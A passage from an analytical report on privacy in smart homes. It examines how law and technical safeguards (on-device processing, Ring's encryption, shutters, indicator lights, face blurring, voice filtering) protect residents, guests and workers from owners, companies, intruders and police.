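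It is unclear whether data protection law applies when employers in Britain film domestic workers at home. An employer might say that filming her own nursery falls under the exemption for "purely" personal or household activity, but employing someone to work there arguably does not, and the Court of Justice reads "purely" narrowly. To find out, a nanny would have to bring a case against the person who pays her and may also house her.

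Criminal law covers the worst cases. Secretly filming someone undressing is a crime in England and in many American states. Monitoring a partner can be part of the English offence of coercive control, but prosecutors must prove that the behaviour was repeated and had a serious effect on the victim. A husband who checks the kitchen camera every afternoon to see whether his wife has gone out may be doing something wrong without committing an offence.

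The manufacturer still has duties to the people in the home, because the household exemption doesn't cover companies. A wife in England could ask the company for the recordings it holds of her. But Amazon advises people who don't own the device to ask its owner to delete recordings, which would mean asking her husband if the device is his.

Lawmakers have good reasons to hesitate to regulate all indoor cameras. Someone would have to enforce the law inside homes, and few people want inspectors there. The disagreement between MacKinnon and Allen about the privacy of the home applies here too. For now, the owner decides about most indoor cameras, and another adult in the house who objects has to persuade her or leave.

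## What technical safeguards fix and what they leave

A wife who can't persuade her husband to take down the kitchen camera might still close its shutter while he is out. Manufacturers and researchers have also built safeguards that analyse recordings inside the house, encrypt them or blur the people in them. Engineers designed most of these to keep out companies and hackers, not a husband who holds the account.

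### On-device processing and Apple's HomeView

On-device processing means a device analyses sound or images itself, without sending them to a company's servers. Wake word detection has always worked this way, and Google's newer Nest cameras keep face data in the camera. Apple went further with HomeView, a smart display it announced in October 2026. It recognises up to six people by face or voice and shows each of them their own apps and calendar.

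Each of the six people needs a "registered personal device" that supports Apple's AI features, according to *Here's how HomeView's facial recognition works* (Miller, 2026). The device must be on the home's Wi-Fi, and its user must have unlocked it recently. These requirements seem to make it harder for an owner to add someone who hasn't agreed, whereas a Ring owner can name any face in her library. Matching faces against only six people should also reduce mistakes. By the formula used earlier for doorbells, with a false match rate of 0.1%, a stranger has a 0.6% chance of being mistaken for one of six people, compared with 4.9% for a library of 50.

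In November 2026 Apple explained how it keeps the camera and microphone data away from the rest of the system. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data*, summarises what happens when HomeView recognises somebody:

1. Sound and pictures go into a Secure Exclave, a sealed-off part of the device with its own small operating system.
2. Software there compares them with the face and voice models of the enrolled people, which it loaded from protected storage at start-up.
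3. It sends the main operating system a short message, for example that it recognised an enrolled user or heard a certain sound.
4. It discards the sound and pictures.

Apple calls this ambient mode. In active mode, the main operating system receives the full sound and picture, but only after a separate controller has confirmed that the indicator light is on.

*Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as stating that the main operating system, apps and Apple itself cannot access data inside an exclave. If the design works, an intruder who took over the main operating system still couldn't extract the recordings, and police couldn't obtain from Apple data the device had deleted. Apple is describing its own chips, and customers have no practical way to check its claims.

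The short messages do leave the exclave. A list of entries such as "recognised Ana, 18:05" would resemble the motion log of the man whose sister put sensors in his flat, but with a name attached. How much it revealed would depend on whether HomeView or an app kept the messages.

The design protects guests less than residents. Like a doorbell with face recognition, HomeView has to scan guests as well as residents, and no light comes on while it does so. The headline of a Korean news report, *애플, 표시등 없는 ‘앰비언트 모드’로 상시 감지…OS엔 메타데이터만 전달한다* (송, 2026), describes this as constant sensing without an indicator light. A guest is better off than on a Ring owner's doorstep, because HomeView discards her picture after the comparison, but it still scans her without asking for her consent.

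### Speech and language models that run at home

When Amazon removed the setting that processed some Echo requests on the device, it argued that its new AI features needed the cloud. Research prototypes suggest that a home computer can do much of the work, though more slowly and a little less well.

Choi, Jung and Kim (2025), in *DESAMO*, built a voice assistant for older people that runs on a small Nvidia computer board. Most assistants turn speech into text and then interpret the text, so a mishearing becomes a wrong action. In one of their examples, conventional software heard "decrease the heating" as "increase". DESAMO's model interprets the sound directly. The researchers tested it on 300 recorded commands from speakers aged 65 and over:

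| System | Commands understood | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| DESAMO | 98% | 3.45 GB |
| Larger speech-to-text model plus language model | 97.33% | 5.20 GB |
| Smaller speech-to-text model plus language model | 96.33% | 3.64 GB |

The percentages correspond to 294, 292 and 289 commands, differences too small to establish that DESAMO is more accurate. The test does show that it performs about as well with less memory. All three systems used the same language model, and none was a commercial cloud assistant. DESAMO also takes around 5.3 seconds to respond, which is a long wait for someone turning on a light. Its model is about 1,700 times the size of the wake word program that researchers found in an early Echo, which partly explains why cheap speakers send requests to a server.

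DESAMO also listens for falls and cries for help by sampling the room's sound at regular intervals, without a trigger phrase. The published test covered only commands, so it doesn't show how often the system would miss a fall or mistake a television scream for a real one.

Open-ended requests are harder for a local model. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, gave the same vague command to GPT-4 in the cloud and to a small version of Llama 3 on a local server. GPT-4 chose a full set of suitable devices, while Llama 3 used only the lights and the music player. Training the small model on real users' settings improved its choice of devices by less than 10%. Training it on examples written by GPT-4 helped much more, but it still did worse than GPT-4. Small models have improved since, so the difference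 may now be smaller.

Their system, HomeLLaMA, therefore answers requests locally but lets a user who dislikes an answer approve sending a disguised version of the request to a cloud model. The researchers report that a study with 100 people found greater confidence in privacy, with an acceptable loss of quality. But confidence is a weak measure of how much information leaks, because participants can't see what a cloud company could work out from the disguised requests.

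Huang and colleagues designed HomeLLaMA to protect against a cloud company that runs the service as promised but learns what it can from the data. It keeps its user profiles, which record topics, preferences and approved requests, on a server in the house. This protects the household from the company, but whoever administers the server may be able to read what everyone else has asked for.

### What on-device processing does about the owner

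On most home cameras, on-device processing limits the company but does nothing to stop an owner from watching the household. A Nest camera that stores its face library in its own memory still alerts a husband when his wife comes in, and the alert gives him the same information as if a server had recognised her.

A householder who runs his own recognition software may gain some freedom, because no company limits the number of faces he can store, deletes the unnamed ones after 30 days or switches the feature off in Illinois. A courier who objected to the face recognition might have nobody to sue except the householder, since Apple defeated a claim over Face ID by arguing that it never held the data. A woman trying to prove that her partner had been watching her couldn't get evidence from the software company either, because it would have no records.

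However, the conclusion is too broad for HomeView. In ambient mode nobody, including the owner, can play back what the camera saw. A message that the device had recognised an enrolled user would not tell an owner whether the nanny had sat down for an hour. DESAMO similarly alerts a caregiver to a possible fall without showing the bathroom. A strict limit on what comes out of the device restrains the owner, and on-device processing makes that limit possible because the recording doesn't have to be sent to anyone.

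A manufacturer can later loosen that limit with a software update. Morgan (2026), in *Your Apple HomeView could be used as a security camera*, reported in November that newly found code pointed to such a function. If Apple released it, the owner could presumably watch the kitchen from work, with the indicator light on. Residents who had accepted a display that recorded nothing would then be living with a security camera.

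### What end-to-end encryption blocks

End-to-end encryption scrambles a recording so that only the user's devices can unscramble it. Ring has offered it as an option since 2021, but the Mozilla Foundation found that the setup process didn't mention it.

According to Ring's August 2026 white paper, each camera forms a group with the owner's phones, tablets and browsers, and all members can work out the keys to the video. Under TAKE, the default Ring is introducing, Ring's servers also belong to the group, which lets them open recent clips. If the owner chooses end-to-end encryption for a camera, the owner's app removes Ring from that camera's group and the remaining members switch to new keys. Ring can't add itself back, because only the owner's apps have permission to do that.

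| | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Today's clips | Owner, people she shares with, and Ring for the features she uses | Owner's devices only |
| Last month's clips | Owner and people she shares with; Ring only if her app sends a key | Owner's devices only |
| Video search, written descriptions and cloud-based alerts | Available | Switched off |
| Sharing a camera with another person's account | Available | Switched off |
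| Cameras that support it | All | Newer ones that can encrypt video themselves |

Under TAKE, Ring deletes its keys after 24 hours, so it can open only about one day's video on its own. For a customer who stores 180 days, that is roughly 0.6% of the total, a large improvement on being able to open all of it. The sealed part of Ring's servers protects the keys, but the software that analyses the video runs outside it. Ring says it is exploring ways to extend the protection. With older cameras, Ring adds the new encryption only after the video has reached its servers. Writing for EFF, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) accept in *Cold TAKE* that TAKE might add a "speed bump" but think doorbells should offer far more privacy.

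Both systems should also help against intruders. Many of the people who broke into Ring accounts in 2019 and 2020 used passwords stolen elsewhere. Under TAKE or end-to-end encryption, someone with a stolen password could log in to the account but couldn't watch the video, because their device would also need the keys.

### What an owner gives up for it

Ring's end-to-end encryption disables fewer features than it used to, but its users still give up a lot. Ring's *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)* lists 22 features that the previous version switched off, including person detection, video descriptions, continuous recording and Familiar Faces. The new version allows continuous recording but still disables every feature that requires Ring to process the picture or sound. Outside apps lose access too, according to Amazon's *Ring Appstore API Release Notes* (2026). An owner who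 loses her phone, her recovery passphrase and every other backup can never watch her old clips again.

Ring's face recognition runs on its servers, so an owner who encrypts her doorbell's video to keep Ring from viewing it also stops Ring from scanning the courier's face. This protects the courier more than any notice by the door would, although the owner and the courier may not realise it.

This side effect depends on where the recognition runs. Apple's HomeKit Secure Video, which works with cameras from several makers, uses end-to-end encryption and still sends alerts for people, parcels, animals and vehicles, according to Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*. It can do both because a hub in the house analyses the video. The owner needs an iPhone and an Apple TV or HomePod. If a manufacturer moved face recognition into the house in the same way,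 the owner could have both encryption and recognition, and the courier would lose his accidental protection.

Encryption leaves some information exposed. Ring's servers still store the time of each recording, and earlier research on camera traffic found that times alone can reveal when a family comes home. According to TechSpot, Ring can still give police non-video information, such as basic subscriber details. That might include recording times.

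End-to-end encryption can make things worse for the other people in the house. When the owner turns it on, Ring removes everyone she had shared that camera with. A husband could turn it on in the sincere belief that he was protecting the family's privacy, and his wife would lose the access that let her see what he saw. TAKE still allows sharing, but a newly added person can't watch anything recorded before she accepted the invitation.

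The white paper also describes an activity log that records when devices join or leave a camera's group, and that nobody can alter without the other members' devices detecting it. This would have helped the survivor who found her partner's phone on the doorbell's list of authorised devices. But the log shows who can watch, not when they watched, and a nanny or teenager without access to the camera can't open it.

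People leaving a relationship have more reason to be cautious about one of TAKE's recovery methods. By default, compatible cameras hold a recovery key, so someone who has lost a phone can sign in on a new one, stand near the camera and regain access. Ring requires physical proximity to stop remote attacks, but a former partner who still knows the password and can receive the login code may also be able to get near the camera. The owner can turn this method off, and it isn't available under end-to-end encryption.

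### Shutters, mute switches and lights

A closed shutter blocks the view of the manufacturer, a hacker and an owner watching from work, and anyone in the room can check it without trusting any software. Ahmad and colleagues, cited in *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025), recommend physical controls such as lens caps for this reason and call the approach "tangible privacy". A shutter doesn't stop the microphone, though, and the owner can open it again. The owner also sees a black picture, which may alert a controlling partner as surely as an unplugged camera would.

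Mute switches are harder to judge because some disconnect the microphone while others tell the software to ignore it, and the two kinds can look the same from the outside. The Saudi woman who said she didn't trust the mute button therefore had reason to doubt it.

Indicator lights work only if software can't switch them off. In 2013, two researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed that they could film through the webcams of some older MacBooks without turning on the light. On Apple's recent MacBook Neo, which shows its camera indicator on the screen, even malicious software that controlled the core of the operating system couldn't film without the indicator appearing, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera*. On HomeView, Pogorelec reports, the controller also checks that the light is bright enough to see and has been on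 for long enough.

People still have to notice the indicator light. In a 2015 laboratory study of laptop webcams by Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues, 45% of participants noticed it while working on the computer, but only 5% did while doing a task on paper in front of the screen. A guest chatting in someone else's kitchen is closer to the second group, and may also not know what a small light on a shelf means.

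The lights on smart speakers proved fairly accurate in the tests described earlier, but an accurate light can still mislead. When HomeView's light is off, no full sound or picture is reaching the main operating system, yet the software may be analysing the faces in the room. Apple can defend this, since people would learn nothing from a light that was on all day.

### Tools that let bystanders ask

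Guest modes often protect the owner's privacy rather than the guest's. According to *HomeView Touts These 5 Privacy Features* (Charlton, 2026), HomeView keeps each user's personal content private and lets guests use shared photo albums and music. This sensibly stops a guest from reading the family's messages, but it gives her no control over what the device does with her face. Notices that appear only in the owner's app, such as Ring's reminder about consent, have a similar weakness because guests may not see them.

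Al Aaraj and Markopoulou's BLINDSPOT lets the bystander tell the camera directly that she wants her face blurred. They built it on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone, and it blurs the face before the phone stores or sends the video. They tried three signals:

| Signal | What the bystander needs | Delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiping a hand across the face | Nothing | About 0.16 seconds | Works only within 3 metres, and the software may misread it |
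| A small flashing light | A cheap LED | Between the other two | Moderate range, and other people may notice it |
| A radio tag | A more expensive device | About 2 seconds | Few people would carry one |

At 30 frames a second, the swipe leaves the face uncovered for about five frames and the tag for about 60. The software also checks that the person signalling is the one whose face it is about to blur. In a small user study, people preferred the tag because it was discreet.

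BLINDSPOT must detect and follow a face to blur it, but it never computes a face template or identifies the person. Other systems do identify people. Cardea, an earlier design the researchers describe, requires people to register their faces in advance so that the camera can recognise them and apply their wishes, which means that anyone who objects to face recognition would have to undergo it first.

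The researchers tested BLINDSPOT on a phone, and using it on a doorbell would raise new problems. Google's Nest software also uses clothing and body size to identify people, so blurring a face might not prevent recognition. The owner would have to buy a camera that lets strangers request blurring, and leave that function on. Few people would buy such a camera for security, because a burglar could request blurring as easily as a courier. BLINDSPOT seems better suited to indoor cameras, where most requests would come from guests and workers the owner already knows.

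### Recording only the owner's voice

*Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes CONCORD, a system for always-listening assistants that checks every voice it picks up and keeps only its owner's speech. On a phone, the check takes about 0.08 seconds for each second of sound.

The researchers tested the voice check on 232 YouTube recordings, about 43 hours in all, and it wrongly accepted other speakers 0.8% of the time. They report that it accepted 99.2% of the owner's speech, but also that it missed about 12%. These two figures can't both be true of the same setting. The researchers say they accept missing some of the owner's speech in return for recording fewer bystanders, so the 12% figure seems safer to use.

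An error rate of 0.8% is low, but an assistant that is always on makes a great many checks. CONCORD examines sound in two-second pieces, starting a new one every 1.5 seconds. If other people speak for half of an hour's conversation, the expected number of pieces it wrongly keeps is:

$$\frac{1800}{1.5}\times 0.008 \approx 10$$

That is about 20 seconds of other people's speech. With an hour of conversation a day, it adds up to nearly two hours a year, more than the 45 minutes estimated earlier for a smart speaker that starts recording by mistake. Scattered two-second pieces reveal less than a ten-second clip, but the errors may not be spread evenly, and a sister who sounds like the owner could be recorded much more often.

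Leaving out the guest's voice also doesn't keep her news private. If the friend in the kitchen says she is leaving her husband and the owner replies, "You're leaving him? When?", the owner's words reveal the news.

CONCORD then tries to fill the gaps by asking the other person's assistant, which decides what to share. It infers how close the two people are from the way they talk, including pet names and references to shared rooms. In tests on artificial dialogues, it judged the relationship correctly 96% of the time and, when it should have withheld information, did so 97% of the time. However, its basic policy is to reveal even highly sensitive information directly to people it classes as intimate. Closeness is usually a fair reason for trust, but a controlling husband would also be classed as intimate. His partner's assistant would need a way to refuse him without revealing that she had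 told it to.

### The safeguards against five watchers

The table shows how well each safeguard keeps a watcher from seeing or hearing someone in the home, assuming that the safeguard works as its makers describe and that the owner has turned it on. BLINDSPOT and CONCORD are research systems, and their rows show what they would do if built into home devices.

| Safeguard | Owner | Other residents | Company | Intruder | Police |
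|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing, with video the owner can play | No protection | None from those with a login | Strong if the video also stays at home | Less to steal from the company, but the home device is still a target | Must go to the owner |
| On-device processing that discards recordings, as in HomeView's ambient mode | Strong, except for the short messages | Same as for the owner | Strong | Strong, unless someone breaks into the exclave | No recording to obtain |
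| TAKE | No protection | Shared users see only clips made after they joined | Strong after 24 hours | A stolen password is not enough | Little from Ring after 24 hours; the owner still has the clips |
| End-to-end encryption | No protection | Strong, unless they use the owner's devices | Strong, except for recording times | A stolen password is not enough | Little from the company; the owner still has the clips |
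| Closed shutter | Until the owner reopens it; sound continues | Until someone reopens it; sound continues | Pictures blocked | Pictures blocked | No new pictures |
| Mute switch | Until the owner unmutes it; pictures continue | Same as for the owner | Sound blocked if the switch disconnects the microphone | Same as for the company | No new sound if the switch disconnects the microphone |
| Indicator light | Warns but doesn't block | Warns but doesn't block | Warns only of what it is built to show | Warns if software can't disable it | No protection for stored clips |
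| BLINDSPOT | Hides the face in the recording; the owner could turn it off | Hides the face | Hides the face | Hides the face | Hides the face |
| CONCORD | Leaves out most of a guest's words, but not the owner's replies | Same, if they can read the transcript | Same, if the transcript leaves the device | Same, if they reach the transcript | Same, if they obtain the transcript |
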